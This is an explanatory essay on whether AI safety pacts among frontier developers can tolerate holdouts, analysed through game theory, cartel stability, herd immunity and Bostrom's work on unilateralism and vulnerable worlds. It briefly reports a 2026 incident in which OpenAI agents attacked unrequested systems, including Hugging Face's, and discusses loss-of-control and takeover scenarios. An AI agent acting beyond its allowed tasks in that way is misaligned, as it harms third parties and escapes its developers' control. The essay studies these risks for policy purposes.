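# Must a collective safety regime bind everyone, or can it tolerate opt-outs?

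## What does it mean for a safety regime to bind everyone?

A safety regime is a set of rules, along with any monitoring and enforcement, meant to reduce a danger that several actors create or share. Arms-control treaties and limits on pollution are older examples. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies proposed a similar arrangement, in which the companies would together slow their development of more capable models. The proposal raised an old question about whether such a regime has to include everyone.

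Suppose ten companies build the most capable AI models. Such companies, and state projects that do the same work, are usually called frontier developers. The ten are considering a common limit on how fast they increase their models' capabilities, so that safety work can keep up. Nine would accept the limit and one would not.

One view is that the nine should wait, or that their agreement will not last if they go ahead. Each of them loses revenue and perhaps its place among the leaders by holding back, while the tenth company profits from the restraint it rejected, so each of the nine has a reason to reconsider. The danger may also be a weakest-link problem, where the outcome depends on the least careful actor. In that case, the nine give up revenue for protection they never receive. This view, which can be called the same-rules view, holds that restraint lasts only if everyone works under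 the same rules, and that a company that stays out undermines it for the rest.

Those who hold the coalition view ask instead whether nine are enough. If the nine have most of the computing power and most of the skilled researchers, their restraint may remove most of the danger, or gain most of the time that safety work needs. The tenth company's refusal is then irritating, and maybe unfair, but the regime still works. Staying out need not be wrong, since the company may pose little danger or have another way of containing it. A rule that no company holds back until all agree also gives the most reluctant company a veto over the safety of the others.

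### Consent, coverage and identical rules

The demand that a regime "bind everyone" conflates three requirements: every actor must consent to the rules, the rules must cover every actor, and the rules must be the same for every actor. A regime can easily meet one of these without meeting the others.

Domestic law binds people who never consented to it. Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument for this in *Leviathan* (1651). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* interprets him as arguing that self-interested people keep the peace when a sovereign sets penalties heavy enough to make obedience the better choice for each of them. AI legislation would work the same way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the frontier developer Anthropic, outlined a possible American law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and limits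 on the pace of development. He argued that only law can secure wide compliance, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Such a law would apply even to American companies that had lobbied against it.

If all ten companies were American, the tenth company's refusal would matter little, because Congress could bind it anyway. It would matter a great deal if that company were in another country, because no legislature would have authority over all ten. Between states, consent is almost the only way to get coverage, which is probably why people so often confuse the two.

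A regime can cover everyone without giving everyone the same duties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five of its members as nuclear-weapon states, while the other members have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Even a uniform rule can affect companies very differently. A fixed ceiling on capability, for example, stops the leader at once but lets a follower catch up. Anyone who says that restraint needs "the same rules" therefore has to specify whether they mean the same wording or the same burden. Companies that worry about losing ground to a rival have reason to want rules that roughly preserve their relative positions, and identical wording is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

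### What outsiders do

Participation means agreeing to be bound by a regime's rules, and compliance means following them. A company can do one without the other, either by signing and then cheating or by following the rules without ever signing.

Publicly supporting a rule is also different from being bound by it. Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026. In November the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which Anthropic had invited to review its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted that estimate with his appeals. But no agreed limit on pace existed, so the company was neither bound by one nor in breach of one. It still chose to put off the first stage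 of training its next model by at least six weeks at the end of November, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported.

Knowing that the tenth company is a non-participant thus says little about its conduct. It might be any of the following:

- **An outsider that creates no danger.** It has stopped training frontier models and sells services that run on older ones.
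- **A free rider.** It stays under the limit anyway, for lack of computing power, but pays nothing towards the shared testing and safety research that protect it along with everyone else.
- **An outsider that goes on creating the danger.** It trains past the limit while the nine hold back.
- **An outsider that meets the aim by other means.** It follows a safety standard of its own that works as well as the common limit.

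Free riding often creates danger as well. Whether it does depends on a distinction, drawn in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, between contributing to a common good by handing over resources and contributing by restraining oneself. In David Hume's example, neighbours drain a meadow together, and one who shirks the digging leaves work undone but adds no water. A polluter who ignores a pollution limit adds to the pollution, and a developer that ignores a limit on dangerous models likewise adds to the danger.

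A company may claim that it can meet a safety regime's aim by other means. When other AI executives called for coordination in September 2026, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg answered that each company is responsible for making its own technology safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He may be right about his own company. But rivals cannot tell whether a company outside the regime is careful or reckless without inspecting it, and a company that declines to join usually declines inspection too. This is part of the case for holding everyone to the same rules, even when the outsider is harmless.

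### Public goods, dilemmas and assurance

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the disagreement more precise. The numbers in the tables below are invented, and only their order and rough proportions matter.

Safety from a shared disaster is a **public good**: nobody can keep others from enjoying it, and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for the rest. Suppose that holding back costs a company 4, and that each company that holds back produces a benefit of 1 for all ten, itself included. The payoff to any one company is then:

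| | None of the other nine hold back | Five of them do | All nine do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | −3 | 2 | 6 |
| **It does not** | 0 | 5 | 9 |

In every column the company does better by 3 if it does not hold back, since holding back would lose it 4 and gain it only 1. Yet all ten would rather have everyone hold back (6 each) than no one (0 each). With nine inside and one outside, the members get 5 each and the outsider gets 9. The nine have good reason to resent this, but 5 is still better than 0, so a free rider alone does not defeat the coalition view. The harder problem for that view is that any of the nine could leave and get 8 instead of 5.

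The **prisoner's dilemma** has the same structure with two players. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the name comes from a story about two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess. In this version, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race. A's payoff comes first, and 4 is the best result.

| | B holds back | B races |
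|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2. If both had held back, each would have got 3. Trust doesn't help, because even if A were certain that B would hold back, A's best reply would still be to race. Something, such as a penalty, has to change the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also covers a version with a third move, opting out, which yields the same middling payoff whatever the other player does. Developers have no such move, because a company that declines a safety regime escapes its rules but remains exposed to everyone else's mistakes.

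In an **assurance problem** (or stag hunt), each actor prefers to cooperate if the others do, but not otherwise. The only change in the table is that racing alone is now worse than mutual restraint.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A only needs to be certain about B. People who say "we would slow down if they did" are describing an assurance problem, and if what they say is true, reliable monitoring might be enough. If they would race against a rival who had slowed down, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and their conditional promise is worth very little.

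A **Nash equilibrium** is a combination of choices in which no player could gain by changing only their own choice. The prisoner's dilemma has one, in which both players race. The assurance problem has two, one in which both hold back and one in which both race, and which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other. An equilibrium can also have some players holding back while others race. Suppose now that the danger disappears for everyone once eight of the ten companies hold back. Each company gains 10 if the danger disappears and still loses 4 if it holds back.

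| | Six or fewer others hold back | Exactly seven do | Eight or nine do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | −4 | 6 | 6 |
| **It does not** | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If exactly eight companies hold back, no member gains by leaving (6 would become 0) and neither outsider gains by joining (10 would become 6), so this is a Nash equilibrium with two companies outside. Another equilibrium is for all ten to race. With nine members, any one of them could do better by leaving. If the threshold rises from eight to ten, the game becomes an assurance problem in which all ten companies must hold back, and a single refusal lowers the payoff of the other nine from 6 to −4. Much of the disagreement between the same-rules view and the coalition view is about where this threshold lies.

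The stable group of eight depends on everyone knowing how many others hold back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same game with voters instead of companies. A voter who doesn't know how many others will take part may reason that her effort is futile if few do and superfluous if many do, and then nobody turns out. Small groups do better. Hume thought that two neighbours could drain their meadow because each would see that his own failure would end the project, but that a thousand neighbours could not. Ten developers are much closer to two neighbours than to a thousand, provided they can see one another's work.

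### Why frontier AI seems to fit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) listed the main dangers as losing control of AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Loss of control means that a system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. His example was an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face's. The damage was small, but he feared that a more capable swarm with similar faults could do catastrophic harm. He also feared that such capability was coming faster because developers now use AI to build the next generation of AI.

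Harm of that kind would reach beyond the customers of the company that caused it, but only that company would get the revenue from being first. This gap between private gain and shared loss produces free-rider problems. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued early on that competition could lead companies to spend too little on safety, and that companies might have to solve the problem together. By July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers had made a similar point in the statement Pacing the Frontier (2026), writing that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei estimated that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, which is why he could call a six-week delay substantial.

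Events in September 2026 came fairly close to the case of the ten developers. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. Zuckerberg distanced himself from the idea a few days later. Any of the labs could in principle have slowed down immediately. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), competition had driven much of their progress, so the proposals relied on mutual action and, to an extent, on regulation.

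Researchers disagree about which game best models the choices developers face. The test set *GT-HarmBench* (2026) uses the prisoner's dilemma for capability races and the stag hunt for the adoption of safe practices. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is a bad strategy even for a selfish developer, because it is very risky and makes opponents much more likely to race too. If that is right, the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model for capability races.

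The answer depends largely on how big the risk is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players who always choose the safe option expect 59 points each. Two who always choose the unsafe option each expect 68 points, multiplied by the chance that their accumulated risk does not wipe them out. If that risk is below about 13 per cent, the unsafe pair expects more points and there is no dilemma. Above that level, both players would do better if both chose the safe option, though the unsafe option still scores more in every round.

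Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also find that the outcome depends on the level of risk, using a different model. They model two firms that care only about profit and can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a chance of a disaster that ends all their profits. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. In a middle range, both racing and pacing (deliberately limiting the speed of development) are equilibria, much as in an assurance problem. When the danger is high, pacing is the only equilibrium, so the firms restrain themselves without a government forcing them to. These results rest on the strong assumption that a disaster hurts both firms, whoever causes it, and that both firms know this. The danger in the model also depends only on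 whichever firm is ahead, so a pause by the firm behind does not reduce it.

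## Can one non-participant cause the disaster alone?

How much harm a single outsider can do depends largely on whether the danger comes from the leading firm alone, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, or from too few companies holding back, as in the game with a threshold of eight.

### How individual actions add up

Economists traditionally treated the supply of a public good as the sum of what each person provides. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other rules. Under a weakest-link rule, the group gets only the smallest individual contribution, while under a best-shot rule it gets the largest. The table compares these with the sum and threshold rules, using the example of ten landowners in a valley by the sea.

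| Rule | What the group gets | Example | If one landowner does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | All contributions added together | Each pumps floodwater out of the valley | The group loses about a tenth of its effort |
| **Threshold** | The full benefit if enough contribute, otherwise nothing | Eight people can lift a fallen tree off the road | Nothing changes, unless only eight were lifting |
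| **Weakest link** | The smallest contribution | Each maintains one stretch of the sea wall | The sea floods everyone |
| **Best shot** | The largest contribution | Each drills for a spring that all can use | Nothing changes, if somebody else finds water |

Real cases are often less extreme. Cornes (2007) also considers "weaker link" and "better shot" situations. In a weaker-link version of the sea wall, the lowest stretch does the most damage, but raising the others still helps a little.

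Hirshleifer concluded that free riding is least severe where everybody has to contribute. A landowner who neglects her stretch of the wall floods her own fields, and her neighbours' work cannot make up for it. With the spring, each landowner can hope that somebody else will pay for the drilling. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in experiments where people contributed in sequence, and the results strongly supported the theory. So people have the least reason to refuse in a weakest-link problem, where a refusal does the most damage. This is reassuring only if the landowner believes in the flood and has as much to lose as her neighbours. A developer that thinks the danger is imaginary has no such reason to hold back.

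In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett (2007) applied a similar typology to countries. As Anomaly (2009) explains in a review, Barrett placed global public goods on a spectrum according to how many countries have to cooperate. One capable country could build a system to deflect an asteroid. Slowing climate change requires most of the large emitters to cooperate, but Monaco and Montenegro could stay out without much effect. Eradicating polio requires every country to cooperate.

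Barrett also devoted a separate chapter to mutual restraint, where states agree on what not to do. Most proposed AI rules are of this kind. If one developer's recklessness is enough to cause a disaster, safety from that disaster is a weakest-link good.

### Vaccination and eradication

Infectious disease shows how the same danger can tolerate outsiders at one level and not at another. Epidemiologists describe how contagious a disease is by its basic reproduction number, R₀, which is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If a share *p* of the population is immune, and people mix at random, each case infects only (1 − *p*) × R₀ others. An outbreak dies out when that number falls below 1, which happens once

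*p* > 1 − 1/R₀.

The disease therefore still disappears when a share of up to 1/R₀ of the population lacks immunity, an effect called **herd immunity**. *Possible Paths to Measles Eradication* (Winter and Moss, 2024) cites the usual R₀ range for measles, 12 to 18, which gives a tolerable share of roughly 8.3 to 5.6 per cent. With an R₀ of 15 and a vaccine that always works, a town of 90,000 could leave 6,000 people unvaccinated.

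This calculation assumes that the unvaccinated are spread evenly, and they often aren't. Winter and Moss describe a Dutch outbreak in 1999–2000 that began with five cases in a small primary school and grew to 2,961, although national vaccination coverage was 96 per cent. The tolerable share also varies from place to place. Fu, Sbarra and colleagues (*Estimating the basic reproduction number of measles in low-and middle-income settings*, 2026) estimated R₀ from 172 surveys of people's antibodies. Only 22 of the estimates fell between 12 and 18, and three quarters were lower. At an R₀ of 5, a fifth of the population could go without immunity, whereas at 30 only a thirtieth could. Whether a regime can tolerate 5 per cent outside it therefore depends on which people those are and on local conditions.

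Eradication is different because it means ending transmission everywhere. In *Global Disease Eradication*, Barrett models it as succeeding only if even the country with the lowest immunity reaches the threshold. For example, smallpox returned to Botswana from South Africa after Botswana had eliminated it, and a high global average level of immunity would not have prevented that.

Barrett's model also shows why the last country may not eliminate the disease. As other countries eliminate it, fewer infections arrive from abroad, so the last country gains less by vaccinating more of its own people. It may prefer to keep the disease at a low level, even though eradication would permanently save every other country the cost of vaccination. In such cases, someone has to enforce the goal even if every country agrees on it.

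A country can also be an obstacle because it lacks the means to take part. Barrett (2007) notes in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that some countries could not have eliminated smallpox without help. Raising the money proved difficult, although theory suggested that other countries would readily pay because the global benefits exceeded the costs by more than 400 to 1. The World Health Organization approved the initial budget by a margin of two votes. In the first seven years of the programme, all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. The campaign still succeeded. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, according to the Center for Global Development, and the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980.

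The campaign had to reach zero cases in every country, but it could do so with many people unvaccinated. In West and Central Africa, health workers switched from mass vaccination to surveillance and containment, which meant finding cases and stopping the spread around them. Foege (1998), in *Confronting emerging infections*, recalls that they reached zero cases on time and under budget.

A single country's refusal would also not have made the campaign pointless. The others would have had to keep vaccinating and watching for imported cases, but they would still have had far less smallpox. Eradication was a weakest-link problem because it required every country to succeed, but the number of lives saved along the way was closer to the sum of what each country achieved. The same question applies to AI, where one holdout might prevent a safety regime from achieving anything or only from fully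 succeeding.

### When the most optimistic actor decides

A single actor can also cause harm with good intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but one estimates that the benefits outweigh them and goes ahead.

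Nobody in their model is selfish. Each of *N* actors wants to take a step only if it would be good for everyone. The step has a true value *V*, which nobody knows, and each actor's estimate is *V* plus a random error. Each acts if its own estimate is above zero. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. If *V* is negative, so that the step would do harm, the probability that a given actor wrongly thinks it beneficial is

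*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*).

The probability that at least one of the *N* makes this mistake, if their errors are independent, is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each actor then has a 15.9 per cent chance of wrongly judging the step to be beneficial, and the chance that at least one actor takes it rises quickly with the number of actors.

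| Number of actors | Chance that at least one takes the harmful step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Only the most optimistic estimate matters, and the most optimistic of twenty actors is likely to be further from the truth than the most optimistic of two, even if the individual actors in both groups judge equally well. Bostrom and colleagues call this the **unilateralist's curse**, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

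"The Unilateralist's Curse" suggests countering this problem by having the actors share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, though this may not settle the disagreement, and the evidence itself is sometimes dangerous to share. It also suggests that each actor correct for its own optimism by asking what the step is worth assuming everyone else rated it lower. In one worked example, where true values vary around zero about as much as the errors in the actors' estimates do, an actor should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54 if there are two actors, and at least 1 if there are four.

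The actors can instead leave the decision to the group, even if they privately disagree with it. They might follow existing law, hold a majority vote, or consider how a vote would go. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action, because height is unrelated to optimism. American microbiologists left a decision to the group in 1974, when they stopped recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

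This depends on the actors being willing to defer. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a vote among five countries in which one intends to go ahead whatever the result. It might be fair to deny that country a vote, but that wouldn't stop it. Partial deference still helps a good deal. Suppose nine of the ten actors in the earlier example abide by a majority vote and one follows its own judgement. A majority will almost never favour the harmful step, so the chance that somebody takes it falls from 82 per cent to about 16 per cent.

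The same argument counts against requiring unanimity. If a treaty takes effect only when every signatory ratifies it, the most pessimistic signatory decides its fate, and good treaties will fail too often. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse. The unilateralist's curse therefore supports rules that cover everyone but take effect without waiting for everyone's consent.

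One objection, raised in the forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, is that people who acted alone have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues also consider it, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most of his colleagues with access would presumably have opposed it. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from a push towards independent action. The historical record also contains only mistakes that humanity survived, so it is weak evidence about a step that could kill everyone.

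### The vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes the strongest case for universal coverage. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition".

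That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing something highly illegal, the world has no reliable way to solve its most serious coordination problems, and people have widely varying motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them too. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half lasting over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

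The need for universal coverage depends on the kind of vulnerability. In the "easy nukes" scenario, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Someone would use one, and deterrence fails against people who do not mind dying. Bostrom also considers a biological technology with which a single malicious act could kill billions. In that case, he argues, it would be unacceptable for "even a single state" to lack the means to prevent such an act. A country that refused to adopt those means because it wanted to protect its citizens' privacy would endanger everyone else. Bostrom thinks that halving the number of people with destructive motives might cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because so few attackers are needed that enough would probably remain.

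A few non-participants are much less dangerous in Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario. The damage builds up slowly from many small contributions, and governments can penalise polluters afterwards, so it is tolerable if a few escape punishment. In "safe first strike", a few powerful states have strong incentives to use a devastating weapon before their rivals do. Changing the intentions of even a few of them could help a lot, though one state's caution may not be enough. Bostrom mentions AI as a technology that might create this situation.

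In his final scenario, a physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet. Universal participation would not prevent this, because the participants would all have misjudged the danger and agreed that the experiment was worth doing.

Coverage without gaps would also have serious drawbacks. For the worst cases, Bostrom describes constant surveillance of every person and a global authority that can compel any state. He acknowledges that such surveillance could help despots stay in power, and that a captured world government might leave nowhere to try a better system. He does not decide whether the protection would be worth these risks. On his argument, some possible technologies would require universal coverage, but he does not show that AI is one of them.

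### Ten developers and one holdout

The case of the ten developers makes it possible to put numbers on this, although the numbers are again invented. Suppose that a developer without safety rules has a 2 per cent chance of causing a global disaster in any year, and that one with rules has a 0.1 per cent chance. The developers' risks are independent. If *k* of the ten stay outside the rules, the probability of at least one disaster in a year is

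1 − 0.98ᵏ × 0.999¹⁰⁻ᵏ.

| Developers following the rules | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 87% |
| Five | 10.1% | 65% |
| Eight | 4.7% | 38% |
| Nine | 2.9% | 25% |
| Ten | 1.0% | 10% |

These figures give each side some support. The single holdout can cause the disaster alone. It nearly triples the risk that would remain if everyone joined, and it accounts for about two thirds of the risk that remains with nine members. But the agreement is still well worth having, because the nine have cut the yearly risk from 18.3 to 2.9 per cent, almost nine tenths of the reduction that all ten could have achieved.

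The result is much worse if any developer without rules is almost certain to cause a disaster, say with a yearly probability of 95 per cent. Nine careful developers and one holdout then face a yearly risk of just over 95 per cent, which is hardly better than having no agreement. A regime covering all ten would leave a risk of 1 per cent.

The holdout may also become more dangerous because the others have stopped. Customers, researchers and investment could move to it, and it could use them to build more powerful systems with no more care. Its yearly risk would have to rise from 2 per cent to about 17.6 per cent, nearly ninefold, for the agreement of nine to be no better than no agreement. That increase is large, but not absurd if the holdout's models become much more capable. The holdout could instead slow down and become safer because it no longer has close rivals.

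The risk also recurs every year, so it accumulates. Without rules, the chance of a disaster passes 50 per cent after about three and a half years. It takes about 24 years if nine developers follow the rules and about 69 if all ten do. If the holdout never joins or changes its methods, the nine have only delayed a probable disaster. Twenty extra years could still be extremely valuable if people used them to make AI safer or to bring the last developer in. Bostrom similarly argues that buying a little time can help with dangerous technologies in general, but does not solve a problem that persists.

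The least obvious assumption is that the developers' risks are independent. Suppose instead that all ten use the same training method, which has a 2 per cent chance of producing systems nobody can control. If it does produce them, one developer using it is enough to cause a disaster. The total risk with no rules is then 2 per cent, because all ten are taking the same risk. If nine give up the method and one keeps using it, the risk is still 2 per cent. The nine have gained nothing unless they use the time to find the flaw and persuade the tenth to stop. The effect of an opt-out therefore depends heavily on whether AI disasters would come from separate mistakes or from a fact about the technology that is the same for everyone.

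### Which AI dangers depend on everyone

Accidents in deployment come closest to a sum, in which each careless company adds to the total damage. For example, a company's customer-service agents may delete records, or its coding agents may break into the wrong system. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 did limited harm and left other developers able to respond. If most AI accidents are like this, a regime that covers nine companies out of ten prevents most of the damage. Zuckerberg's view that each company should make its own technology safe makes the most sense for such accidents, at least where the company's own customers bear the loss.

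Openly released models are different because the developer cannot recall the copies. Once it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone with suitable computers can run the model. This is close to a pure case of the unilateralist's curse. If ten developers each sincerely ask whether a release would do more good than harm, the one with the most favourable estimate decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues give a parallel from the late 1970s, when staff at the *Progressive* magazine worked out how the hydrogen bomb functions and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was harmful.

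Releasing a model adds little harm if it is no more capable than those already available. If it lets people do something new, the harm depends on how many people want to misuse it and whether defenders can prepare. With enough warning, software companies can fix a vulnerability before attackers find it. Protecting a population against a new pathogen is much slower. A regime could therefore tolerate a holdout that releases models a year behind the leaders if the threat is cyberattacks, but perhaps not if it is biological weapons.

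People disagree most sharply about loss of control of a superhuman system. Some, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has proposed an international agreement against building superintelligence, expect such a system to overpower everyone, which would make this a weakest-link problem with no margin for error. Others expect several developers to have systems of similar strength, so that the rest could detect and contain one that went wrong. The outcome would then depend partly on the best defence, and members with good systems could offset some of what a reckless outsider does. The disagreement is largely about how fast a system can improve. If it can improve itself far beyond its rivals within weeks, their defences will be out of date when they need them. If improvement is slower or hard to keep secret, one holdout is less likely to cause the disaster alone.

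Even on the most pessimistic view, a safety regime needs to bind only those able to build the dangerous system, not every country or company. A state without the necessary chips and researchers can stay outside without adding to this risk, as long as it doesn't host or supply a developer that has them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even a capable outsider would add no risk until it caught up with the leader. That conclusion fails if the leader has safely passed a dangerous level of capability and a careless follower then reaches the same level.

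One laboratory may discover how to make a powerful system controllable, and if it publishes the method, nobody else has to repeat the work. That makes the discovery a best-shot good, and on Hirshleifer's account developers are likely to invest too little in it. But the method protects the world from loss of control only if the developers of dangerous systems use it. A coalition can therefore solve the technical problem without a holdout's help and still be in danger if the holdout refuses to apply the solution.

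Competitive pressure can make all the disasters more likely, though it is not one itself. An outsider that is far behind puts little pressure on the nine members, but a close rival can make each of them want to shorten its safety tests. The calculation above assumed that each member's risk stayed at 0.1 per cent whatever the holdout did. If pressure from a rival raised it to 1 per cent each, the total yearly risk would be about 10.5 per cent instead of 2.9, even if all nine formally remained in the agreement.

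## Why would anyone stay in an agreement that others can refuse?

If nine of ten developers stay careful, they may be able to remove most of the danger, but each would rather be the one that opts out. No government can compel companies in different countries to stay in an agreement, so the agreement has to be **self-enforcing**, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

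### Internal and external stability

The idea comes from the study of cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) describes an industry in which some firms restrict their output to raise the price. The other firms sell as much as they like at the higher price, so they earn more than the cartel's members. The members still earn more than they would without a cartel.

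It seems to follow that every cartel falls apart, since each member would rather be outside. But a firm that leaves and starts producing freely also pushes the price down, and it may end up earning less outside than it earned inside. Let *M*(*s*) be what each member gets when there are *s* members, and *O*(*s*) what each outsider gets. A stable cartel meets two conditions:

- **Internal stability:** no member gains by leaving, so *M*(*s*) ≥ *O*(*s* − 1).
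- **External stability:** no outsider gains by joining, so *O*(*s*) ≥ *M*(*s* + 1).

A member may prefer the outsiders' payoff, *O*(*s*), but it cannot get that by leaving, because its departure shrinks the cartel to *s* − 1 members.

d’Aspremont and colleagues proved that a finite number of identical firms can always form a stable cartel. Start with one member and keep adding firms for as long as the next one gains by joining. The process stops when no outsider wants to join or none is left. Nobody wants to leave at that point either, because the last firm to join did so at a profit and all the members are alike. The proof fails for an industry of infinitely many tiny firms, where one departure has no effect on the price. Nor does it promise a large cartel. In their worked example the only stable cartel has three members, however many firms the industry contains beyond that.

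### Four developers out of ten

The earlier simple model of a public good shows how this works for restraint. A developer that holds back gives up *c* = 1 and provides *b* = 0.3 to each of the ten developers, including itself. If it holds back alone, it has a net loss of 0.7. If all ten hold back, each gets 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2. If *s* developers hold back, each member gets *bs* − *c* and each outsider gets *bs*.

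*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) uses *k* for the smallest number of participants who gain by restraint even if nobody else joins. Here *k* is 4, because three developers would get 3 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.1 each and four would get 4 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.2 each.

| Members holding back | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
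| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.0 | – |

Suppose each developer first decides whether to join, and the members then see how many have joined and decide together whether holding back is worthwhile. If three developers joined, they would decide against it, since each would lose 0.1 by holding back.

Four would go ahead. If one of them then left, the other three would each lose 0.1 by continuing, so they would stop. The one that left would get 0, not the 0.9 it would have got if they had continued, so it does better to stay and get 0.2.

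A fifth developer has no reason to join. Joining would lower its payoff from 1.2 to 5 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.5, because its own restraint would subtract 1 and add only 0.3.

Any agreement with more than four members loses some of them. If one of five leaves, the remaining four still gain by holding back, so they carry on and the one that left gets 1.2 instead of 0.5. Even with all ten inside, a developer that left would get 2.7 instead of 2. Leaving always gains a developer 0.7 if the others carry on, so an agreement is stable only when a single departure would end it, and four is the only size that meets this condition. *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2006) gives the general rule for this model, that the stable size is the smallest whole number at or above *c*/*b*, which is 3.33 here.

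The result is poor for everyone, and worst for those who cooperate. The four members get 0.2 each and the six outsiders 1.2 each, for a total of 8. Full membership would bring the ten developers a total of 20. The model also doesn't determine which four will join. There are 210 possible groups of four, and every developer would prefer to be outside whichever group forms. If they all wait for others to volunteer, there may be no agreement.

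Schelling's *k* can also change with the number of actors. In one of his examples, a harbour clogs when more than 40 vessels use it at once, and some shipowners agree to operate only a third of the time. With 100 owners, the agreement works if 90 join, because they have 30 vessels out at any moment and the ten outsiders bring the total to 40. With 120 owners, all of them have to join. New frontier developers could likewise leave an AI agreement unable to tolerate opt-outs.

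### Why the need for cooperation can weaken it

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, extended the theory from cartels to treaties with two models. The first determines the number of signatories, their terms and the outsiders' response simultaneously. The second treats the agreement as a game that countries repeat indefinitely, so they can punish one another for past conduct. In both models, agreements can improve little on no cooperation when many countries share the resource.

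In the simple model, with a hundred developers instead of ten and the same *b* and *c*, the stable agreement would still have four members. Full membership would now be worth 29 to each developer, but an agreement of four would achieve only 4 per cent of the possible gain.

Raising the benefit of restraint doesn't help either. With ten developers and a cost of 1, the results are:

| Benefit of one developer's restraint to each | Stable number of members | Each member gets | Each would get if all ten joined |
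|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.15 | 7 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.2 | 5 |

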